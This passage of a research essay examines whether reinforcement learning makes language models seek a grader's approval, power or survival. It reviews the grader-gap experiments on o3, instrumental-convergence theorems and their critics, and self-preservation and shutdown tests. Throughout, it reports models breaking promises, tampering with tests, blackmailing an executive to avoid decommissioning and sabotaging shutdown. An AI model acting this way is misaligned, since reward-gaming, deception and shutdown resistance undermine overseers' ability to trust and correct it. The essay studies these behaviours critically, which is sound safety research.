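
The solution is to instil two opposing preferences at once, then do the same to a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. Let $f$ be a feature of the code, such as using comprehensions, and $\neg f$ its opposite, such as using loops. $G$ is the grader and $D$ a rival authority, such as the developer or users. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

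where $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often the feature appears in the code of the copy that learned that the grader prefers $f$ and the rival prefers $\neg f$. The second term is the rate for the other copy.

In an invented example with users as the rival, one copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and it uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs. A second copy learns that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions, and it uses comprehensions in 40%. The grader gap is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points. If neither preference affected the model's choices, the gap would be zero, however often it used comprehensions to begin with. If the model followed users' preferences, the gap would be negative.

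Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore subtract the log-odds $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$ instead of the rates. The gap in the invented example becomes 0.85 − (−0.41), or about 1.25. The gap between 99% and 95% is only 4 points, but in log-odds it is about 1.65, larger than the gap in the invented example.

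### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues measured this gap at four checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They chose three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code handles errors or stops when one occurs. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. They tested each copy on 14 coding evaluations, with about 300 samples per evaluation.

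On average over the evaluations, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader. The researchers calculated the probability that the gap between the grader and each of the three other parties had grown from the first checkpoint to the last, and all three probabilities rounded to 1.000. The gaps among the other parties stayed comparatively flat, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (probability 0.98), by much less.

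Individual evaluations were less consistent. The gap clearly grew against every rival on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that it had grown against users was only 0.17. The researchers don't know why, but models may recall the instilled preferences less often in some settings.

Recall could also explain part of the overall rise, because the late checkpoint mentioned the instilled preferences in its reasoning more often than the early one. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the probability that the gap grew was still at least 0.997 for each rival. But this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the 14 evaluations. More reassuringly, all four checkpoints could state the preferences accurately when asked directly.

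These probabilities account for chance variation in the samples from each copy, but not for variation between fine-tuning runs. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning run five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other. That spread is small compared with the main effects, but it may understate the variation because the five runs shared most of their documents. The main uncertainty is that the rise was observed in a single reinforcement learning run of one model.

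### When honesty is what the grader rewards

Because quotation marks don't matter much, Højmark's team also tested honesty in the promise-breaking experiment. The model needs a restricted tool to finish its task, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if it promises never to use the tool. The gap between the rates under the two beliefs about the grader grew from 16 points at the early checkpoint (40% and 24%) to 78 points at the late checkpoint (87% and 9%). Each rate is based on about 300 samples.

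The late checkpoint had already broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. When the model learned instead that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its word, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. So reward-seeking can produce honest behaviour, but only while the model thinks honesty earns reward.

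In a second test, a model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. The two beliefs again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

### Checking the measure on models with known aims

The researchers also tested whether their measure could identify an aim they had trained into a model. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. For the copy trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points. But on the other three evaluations, the copy trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. Gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader before this training, which moved it towards users without fully reversing the preference. Changes in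 the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute size.

Redwood Research's two reward-hacking models provided a more independent check. On short Python tasks, with about 1,000 samples per copy, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the hacker trained from it. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, hacking training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points. One possible reason for Kimi's small gap is that it was slower to become reward-seeking than gpt-oss, which was already Redwood's impression. Another is that the documents were about OpenAI's graders, which Kimi may not have connected with its own training.

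The two hackers also show that tampering and reward-seeking can be only loosely connected. After the document training, the Kimi hacker edited test files in 13% of attempts at a hackable task and the gpt-oss hacker in only 2%, yet the gpt-oss hacker had by far the larger grader gap. It more often cheated by writing a special case into its solution to pass an impossible test.

### Thinking about the grader

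A reward-seeker has to represent its grader, and other recent models do this too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes how researchers looked for this *grader awareness* in coding environments used for training. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and used a tool to turn the model's activations at those tokens into short descriptions. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader, and whether Mythos 5 was trying to satisfy the grader or had only registered that one existed.

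Both kinds of awareness became more common during training, mostly in environments where Anthropic saw a high risk of grader exploitation. Mythos 5 almost never mentioned the grader in its visible text. The tool can produce false descriptions, but a simpler method of reading activations gave broadly consistent results.

A model can know that something is grading it and not care, so awareness alone is not reward-seeking. To see whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the related activations. Mythos 5 then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct less, and announced less often that it was following instructions. Its reward in these environments also fell. Thinking about a grader therefore had some influence on the model's behaviour, mainly on how it presented its work.

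Awareness was also low in real coding sessions at Anthropic. The company saw no sign of serious effects on alignment, though the version of the model it studied differed in important ways from the released one.

The o3 checkpoints did more than polish their presentation. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, they looked for or opened the grading program in up to a third of samples, although no synthetic documents had given them a reason to.

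### Is it a drive or only deference?

A sceptic could object that the grader gap measures deference to a belief instilled by training. A model that has just trained on thousands of documents about a grader's taste might follow them as it would any style guide, without having a drive for reward.

Simple deference to the documents can't explain the gap, because each copy trained on equal amounts of text about the grader and its rival. It can't easily explain the rise either, since every checkpoint received the same documents. When the researchers asked models to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint rated all of them slightly lower, by roughly similar amounts. This suggests that the rise didn't come from later checkpoints finding the documents about graders more believable than those about users or leadership. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because such ratings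 may not reflect how deeply fine-tuning instils a belief.

Deference to the grader is harder to rule out. A model might treat the grader as defining its task, and follow it as an employee follows a specification. Some of the gpt-oss models reasoned about a hierarchy of authorities and gave OpenAI's grader high priority because it belonged to OpenAI. The honesty test counts against this explanation for o3, since OpenAI's leadership would rank above its grader in any such hierarchy. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats lying as a failure in all cases. It then concluded that the grader would not pass an honest report of failure, and broke its promise.

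By the definition of a drive used here, the late checkpoint has a drive for the grader's approval in tasks like these, whatever its reasons. It consistently switches to a different action when it believes that action will win approval, and it accepts a conflict with its developers to do so. But the experiments can't show whether it values approval for its own sake, and nearly all the tasks were short programming exercises.

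### What the rewards had in common

Apart from the self-assigned grades, none of these rewards specified the grader's approval as a goal. A unit test checks a program's output, and a reward model scores an answer. But doing whatever the grader checks earns a high score under all of them, whereas skipping tests works only where a model can skip them, and serving the user's intention works only where the grader measures it well. Under the covariance rule, training can therefore strengthen a tendency to follow the grader in any environment where it raises the score, while a narrow trick gains only in its own environment. Predicting this tendency requires examining the rewards together, because someone who read each one separately would miss it.

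A forecaster would also need to know how easily the model can discover what the grader checks. Anthropic's results suggest that this kind of analysis is useful. It had classified its environments by risk, based on their prompts and objectives, and grader awareness was concentrated in the high-risk ones. But a forecaster couldn't tell from the rewards whether a model knows enough about its own training to think of a grader at all. An agent that knows only its maze, for example, can't learn to target a grader, whatever its reward.

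It is less clear that the rewards have to be flawed. If a grader always rewards what users want, a reward-seeker and a model that cares about users earn the same score, so training favors neither and doesn't remove existing reward-seeking. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning. Their comparison of Redwood's hackers with the original models can't separate the effect of hackable tests from the effect of further reinforcement learning. Separating them would require a third model that received the same training but with tests it couldn't cheat.

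Anthropic's September 2026 results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that a model can succeed at cheating less often without thinking less about its grader. Some of the model's computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and the guessing spread to other computer-use environments. Overall, though, its rate of successful cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent model. It still mentioned being graded about as often as an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on matched coding tasks, and it did so more often in coding than in environments meant to train alignment.

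## Does having almost any goal imply seeking power?

The explanations of sycophancy and grader awareness depend on details of the scoring, but another argument for expecting an unrewarded drive doesn't depend on the objective at all. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same means. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips, win at chess or cure a disease will usually do better if it stays switched on and has more money, information and computing power. So any training that gives a model a lasting goal may also give it a reason to want these things, whatever the objective scored.

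The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable goal-directed systems would have such "basic drives" by default, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the means that they and others have proposed, including survival, resources, information, better reasoning, keeping options open and keeping one's final goal unchanged. The last is included because an agent that wants many paperclips will probably get fewer if someone changes its goal to having few. Tarsney treats many of these means as forms of power.

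Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's version combines. The first is that certain means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those means. The first claim doesn't automatically imply the second. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it.

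Applying the thesis to a training run requires a further claim, that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defends this claim separately. The reasoning is the same as for schemers, which are models that behave well in training so that they can pursue their goals later. But training doesn't favor such a goal over honest helpfulness if both earn the same reward.

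Zador and LeCun, who trace the survival instinct to natural selection, might reply that this argument projects human ambition onto machines. Joe Carlsmith answers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the argument depends on the usefulness of power, not on machines resembling people. But he takes seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that developers, unlike evolution, can try to prevent power-seeking and may not find it very hard.

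### A theorem about most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the first claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The agent's world is a finite set of states, such as the positions in a simple game. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy collects the highest possible total reward, where a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. An agent with $\gamma$ near 1 is patient, and one with $\gamma=0$ considers only the next state.

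They measure the power of a state $s$ by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get from $s$ if its reward function is $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions.

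Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a single outcome, where it stays forever. Right leads to a junction, from which it can reach any one of three other outcomes and stay there. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of $k$ rewards averages $k/(k+1)$, so POWER is 1/2 on the left and 3/4 at the junction.

Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. A sufficiently patient agent heads for the outcome worth 4, since rewards along the way hardly matter. That outcome is on the left in 6 of the assignments and on the right in 18, so going right is best in three quarters of them. With one outcome on the left and $n$ on the right, the share is $n/(n+1)$.

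Any four different numbers would give the same result, and this is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions. They start from any reward function and rearrange which state gets which reward. They then prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many of the rearranged versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Every version counts equally, however unlikely a developer would be to choose it.

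The result holds only under certain conditions. An agent with $\gamma=0$ compares only the two possible next states, so it has no reason to prefer the right. The larger set must also contain a copy of the smaller one, with the same structure but different states. And an agent can have good reason to pass up power. In one of the paper's examples, one path leads to a place from which the agent can reach three outcomes, and a more direct path leads to a place from which it can reach only two of them. The first place has more POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3), but for two thirds of reward functions it is a detour.

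Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. This makes it like the outcome on the left, so patient optimal agents tend to end up somewhere else. Similarly, most reward functions would make Pac-Man avoid a nearby ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. The result also applies to cases that don't involve death or shutdown. It equally implies that a robot tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, and a related result suggests that the robot tends not to break a vase straight away, since that would reduce its options. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but did not prove, that patient optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

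### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Real agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimality. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function, and call it *retargetable* if changing the parameter can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes, $A$, to another set, $B$. Suppose that every parameter setting that favours $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that favour $B$, and that no two settings share a rearrangement. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$.

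In the Pac-Man example, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. If the agent values them at 10, 5 and 0, it chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival. The same holds for an agent that always picks the outcome it values least, and for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes. A rule that chooses death whatever the values are is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

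Retargetability doesn't require a drive. One of their rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and selects death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Five of the six numbers lead to survival, but the rule would not search for another way to survive if its usual one stopped working.

To apply the theorem to training, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision rule, which takes the reward function as its parameter and produces a trained policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get an agent out of the first room. Rearranging the rewards for items such as keys and swords can't change that, so this training is not retargetable towards other rooms. An algorithm that explores further can find a sword outside. If its agent stays in the first room because keys are worth more, swapping the two rewards will make the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli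 expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because people value algorithms that can learn many different tasks. On this view, the tendency to seek power grows with general ability.

That is plausible for tasks an algorithm can already tell apart, but training can be retargeted from one outcome to another only if the two differ in the training data. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always at the end wall, so moving the reward from the coin to the wall would have changed almost nothing about training. Even an algorithm that explored better could not have been redirected from one to the other.

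### Trained agents in new situations

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use this lack of separation as a premise in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's actions in training were optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. They then put the agent in a state it never encountered in training, where it can either shut down or carry on.

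Their proof is short. Let $a$ be the reward of the shutdown state, which the agent receives once. Let $b$ be the reward of another unfamiliar state, to which the agent can return again and again, and $V$ the number of visits it can expect to make, with later visits discounted. If the agent is patient enough, $V$ is greater than 1. Suppose shutdown is the best choice. Then, leaving ties aside,

$$a\ge Vb>b .$$

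If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown gives a reward of $b$, while returning to the other state gives at least $Va$, which is more than $a$ and therefore more than $b$. The agent then does better by avoiding shutdown. Because neither state appeared in training, the swapped reward function fits the training just as well as the original. If there are $n$ states like the second one, every compatible goal that favours shutdown has $n$ compatible counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, or three quarters when $n=3$.

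Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent has learned a goal, and training has in effect picked that goal at random from the goals compatible with its training. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent is patient. No reward is negative, because an agent that expected only bad outcomes might prefer to be shut down. The agent also cannot return from the new situation to any state from training.

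The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the hardest of these to accept. The compatible set doesn't restrict rewards in unfamiliar states, so it includes goals such as solving the training levels and then standing still as soon as anything looks new. The CoinRun agents kept running right and did not behave as if their goals had been drawn at random from this set. Networks carry over what they have learned to unfamiliar states, which is also why the similar count for addition failed.

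### Do real goals resemble random ones?

The critics mainly object to this kind of counting, which all three papers use. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, not what would happen if nobody exercised any judgment. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they added that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs an argument, which the theorems don't provide.

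In the later paper, Thorstad gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person nearly became one. If we added blackmail and murder to the person's options, most rearrangements of the values would favour a crime, but the person would be no more likely to commit one.

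A small change to the fork makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a lottery decides which outcome the agent will value most. Shutdown has $w$ tickets and each of the $n$ alternatives has one. The agent then avoids shutdown with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+w}.$$

Counting every rearrangement equally amounts to setting $w=1$. If careful training raises $w$ to 27, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown is only 10% with three alternatives, but 97% with a thousand. These figures assume that each new option adds its own weight, in which case no fixed amount of care would be enough in an environment with many options. Thorstad's example suggests that this assumption is wrong. Adding crimes to the list did not make crime more likely, because the person's upbringing counts against all of them together.

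This seems right for options that training treats as a group. If a model has learned to accept correction in general, inventing a thousand new ways to resist doesn't make it more likely to do so. The counting argument is stronger where training leaves behaviour undetermined. But which cases those are depends on how a particular network generalizes, and we can't identify them by counting rearrangements.

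### What counts as one outcome?

The number of options also depends on how one describes them. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there.

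Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for the theorem's defenders. If they accept the result, designers have an easy way to get rid of a dangerous agent. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, they admit that the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do. The second answer is better, because an agent that wants paperclips gets none in Dreamland, however many states it contains. But the same answer applies to the original theorem. If an agent's goal doesn't distinguish between ways of staying switched on, a thousand of them are no more attractive than one.

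Turner and Tadepalli illustrate a similar problem with Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the agent has five possible first actions and will die unless it chooses the one that takes it down a ladder. If the reward depends on the first action, four times as many rearrangements of the reward favour the other actions as favour climbing down, so the agent tends to die. If the reward depends on later outcomes, most of which the agent can reach only by surviving, it tends to climb down. To choose between these predictions, a forecaster has to know what kind of goal the agent has.

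### Many goals and many kinds of power

The mathematics allows for an agent with several goals, since one reward function can combine a liking for money with a strong dislike of robbery. Thorstad's bank example undermines the step from "power would help with this goal" to "the agent will accept what it must do to get power". Tarsney's partial reply is that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the usefulness of power could still determine whether the agent seeks it. But developers do know something about a model, since they can train it to be averse to seeking power.

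Tarsney's own theorems avoid some of the earlier assumptions, such as rewards that add up over time. In them, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events, and it has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. If one branch offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose it. If the branch also extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that stays alive could always do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it.

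Few real choices are so one-sided, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Tarsney proves that in such cases the choices can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are four final outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise any one to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, while one that is hard to please values a single outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

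| Best expected utility | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each agent wants a different kind of power, and without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict which branch a random agent will take. Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain almost total control. Almost any such agent would want to be able to bring about nearly any outcome, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. The thesis is therefore more useful for predicting how a single system far stronger than its rivals will behave than how one of many competitors will.

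The philosopher Dmitri Gallow emphasizes how much agents' means differ. In the fork, three quarters of agents go right, but they then split evenly among the three outcomes there, so no more than a quarter of all agents choose the same outcome. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, only a few tendencies remain: to preserve options, to preserve one's current goals and to leave less to chance. Gallow also argues that taking power away from people may not preserve options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. That depends on whether the agent wants anything from people, but it means that keeping options open and seizing control can be different strategies.

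### Turner's later doubts

Turner became one of the theorems' sharpest critics. After the first paper, another researcher objected that optimal policies tell us little about real agents. The researcher argued that a human who was optimal at reproducing would be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help us predict what people do. Turner at first disagreed, but later called this a serious error and regretted spending thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems.

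Turner thinks the main problem is the assumption that a trained agent pursues its reward function, and says the first paper makes this mistake very strongly. The second makes it less, partly because it also covers learned policies. Turner and Tadepalli also warn in a footnote that reward need not describe what a trained agent wants. Without that assumption, proving that a result holds for most reward functions does not prove that it holds for most trained policies.

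Turner did not withdraw the mathematics, and still considers it informative about systems that choose actions by their results, such as how many diamonds or paperclips a decision will produce. Turner also thinks the second paper has some chance of applying to realistic training. This position is reasonable, because the theorems describe what follows once a system has lasting goals about the world, but give no reason to think that training will produce such a system.

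### Applying the theorems to one training run

The theorems concern the share of rearranged reward functions that favour an option, so a result of 3/4 does not mean that the next model has a 75% chance of resisting shutdown. To get a probability for that model, its developer would need to know how likely each goal is after training one particular starting model with one reward function and one dataset. That depends on which goals the data distinguish and on what the network learns easily, as in the maze experiments of Brown and Young.

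Researchers can test retargetability. Turner suggested training agents in simulated environments with many reward functions and checking whether changing the reward reliably changes where the agents end up. If it doesn't, the theorem gives no reason to expect that kind of training to produce power-seeking. Even if it does, the result is about the training method, not any one trained model.

To tell whether a particular model has a reason to seek power, its developer would have to establish what its goal is and how far into the future that goal extends. The late o3 checkpoint had a drive for the grader's approval in short programming tasks. If that drive covers only the current task, the model would lose the approval if it were shut down halfway through, but would lose nothing if it were shut down after grading. A model with a drive for approval on every future task has a reason to prevent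 shutdown at either point. Both models could have trained on the same reward function and earned identical scores.

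## Do power-seeking and self-preservation grow in training that does not reward them?

The instrumental-convergence theorems don't establish whether a given training run will make a model more inclined to seek power, so researchers have to test trained models. Training a model to produce correct mathematics or working code doesn't directly reward survival or acquiring resources. If it still strengthened a tendency to pursue them, tests repeated during training should show an increase.

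### What the tests measure

Perez and colleagues (2022) used questionnaires to ask models about being shut down and having their goals changed. According to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models stated stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and models with more RLHF training stated stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. The RLHF result looks like self-preservation growing during training, but stated preferences may have little to do with how a model acts. RLHF also rewards whatever raters like, so it may have rewarded this preference.

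In a written scenario, a model reads about a situation and describes what it would do. Some of these prompts come close to asking for bad behaviour. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks the model for both "superficial thoughts" for users to see and "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone". If either leads to a decision that protects the model's existence, the paper counts the answer as self-preservation. The answer would count even if the model invented a sinister inner voice only because the prompt requested one.

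Simulated agent tasks come closest to testing for a drive. The model issues commands and sees their results, so researchers can block one route to an outcome and check whether it tries another. But many scenarios leave only one route. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), leading models in an Anthropic study blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs when a simulated company threatened to decommission them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) objects that this scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. It compares the models to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't help us predict what he does offstage.

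### One model at sixteen points in training

InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people. In one, an AI is organizing a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for the AI's plan, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

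Yufei He and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning pursue such means more than RLHF models do. Comparing finished models can't settle this, because the models also differ in size, data and developer. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoid the problem by following a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They tested it after SFT, after preference training with DPO, at 13 points during RLVR, and at the end. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The *instrumental rate* is the share of scenarios where the answer scored at least 0.5. The last column of the table shows how often a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o about whether an answer reached that threshold.

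| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% | 65.8% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 61.8% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

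The evidence that RLVR raised the rate is weak, although Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate rises early in RLVR and then falls. Most of the increase came during preference training (DPO), before RLVR began, and the five RLVR checkpoints before step 200 average 37%, about the same as after DPO. At the step 200 peak, the behaviour appeared in only six more scenarios than at the DPO checkpoint, and the peak was gone by the next measurement. With 76 scenarios and 13 intermediate checkpoints, one checkpoint would probably stand out by chance. Even the increase during preference training is uncertain. The behaviour appeared in 18 new scenarios and disappeared from 8, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely.

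The later fall has better support. Between SFT and the end of RLVR, the behaviour disappeared from 13 scenarios and appeared in 3. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The drop during RLVR is larger, from 29 scenarios to 9. The paper's significance tests compare the scores after SFT with those at the end of RLVR. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for these tests, while the main text gives 0.009 and 0.02. Both tests are one-sided, and two-sided tests would roughly double these values. With either set of p-values, there is moderate evidence of a fall since SFT and stronger evidence of a fall during RLVR.

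All of this depends on GPT-4o's scores. The two judges agreed on 68.75% of answers on average. At every checkpoint, the agreement rate is within four points of 100% minus the instrumental rate, and at most checkpoints the two are identical. We would expect this if Gemini had rated nearly every answer harmless throughout training. The average difference between the judges' scores also fits this explanation, because it almost equals GPT-4o's average score at each checkpoint. So Gemini probably rated hardly any answers as power-seeking at any stage, in which case its scores confirm neither the rise nor the fall.

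The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer is another problem, because a reasoning model can easily use that many before it states a plan. If RLVR made the model reason for longer, more answers from later checkpoints may have been cut off before they contained anything for GPT-4o to mark. The instrumental rate would then fall without any change in the model's disposition. Alparslan and colleagues don't report how many answers reached the limit at each checkpoint, so their study doesn't rule this out. Retesting the first and last checkpoints with a higher limit would be a simple check.

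A larger model from the same family, OLMo-3-32B-Think, fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of RLVR. This makes a fluke less likely, but the researchers tested it at only those two checkpoints, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

If the fall is real, it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily increases power-seeking regardless of what it rewards. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks mathematics answers gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. That explanation is consistent with the covariance rule. Training on long tasks, where an agent can lose its work or run out of resources, might have a different effect.

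### The same decision in two roles

Models may have learned to deny wanting to survive, so *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looks for inconsistent decisions rather than relying on what models say they want. A model is shown benchmark scores for two AI systems, with the newer one better by up to 5 percentage points on average, and asked whether to replace the older system with the newer one. It is told in one version that it is the deployed system, and in the other that it is the proposed replacement. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when told it is that system, but recommends switching when told it is the new one.

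Among 23 models, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering, and 13 models were above 40%. A model answering at random would reach 25%, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25% of the time, which Migliarini and colleagues almost never saw. They also asked the models to decide as an outsider. Models in that role often kept the old system too when the difference in scores was small, so some reluctance to switch is reasonable. But for the models with the highest rates, their decisions in the deployed role agreed only weakly with their decisions as an outsider, or tended to be the opposite.

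This is good evidence of bias, but the bias may come from the role the model was given. A person asked to speak for a product would probably defend it without caring whether it survived. The models' answers also changed when the role was described differently. Calling the successor a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rate for Qwen3-30B-Instruct by 8.7 points, and telling the model to accept replacement lowered it from 76.6% to 32.1%. A low rate doesn't guarantee good judgment. In a test with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with lower scores.

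The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-30B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, had a self-preservation rate of 33.2%, less than half that of the Instruct version made from the same base model. Reinforcement learning may have reduced self-preservation, but thinking before answering can produce a difference this large by itself. When the researchers switched off reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B, its rate rose from 41.6% to 85.6% although its weights stayed the same. Reasoning may also help models recognize the test. Adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt lowered the Thinking version's rate by 13.5 percentage points but did not lower the Instruct version's.

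### Three explanations and what they predict

When a model resists shutdown in a test, the cause could be that task training has made survival useful. The model has learned to finish tasks, and it can't finish them while switched off. If so, it should resist in the middle of a task but not after completing it, and cancelling the task should remove the resistance. Resistance should also grow as training makes the model more determined to finish and better at planning.

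Another possibility is that *models imitate stories about AI*. Pretraining text includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a model may continue a dramatic scene the way such scenes usually go. If so, its behaviour should depend on how that text portrays AI, and the tendency should exist before reinforcement learning begins.

Another possibility is that *the prompt makes the act look requested*. A model told both to finish a task and to allow shutdown has to guess which instruction matters more. If this explains the resistance to shutdown, clearer instructions should remove it, and models should hesitate in the same way over harmless conflicts. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless control in which a model is instructed to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better.

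More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and the prompt can be one of them. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, found that adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt was the main driver of scheming.

### Conflicting instructions in shutdown tests

In the best-known shutdown test, from Palisade Research, a model works through math problems until a message warns that requesting the next one will trigger a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* summarizes more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown.

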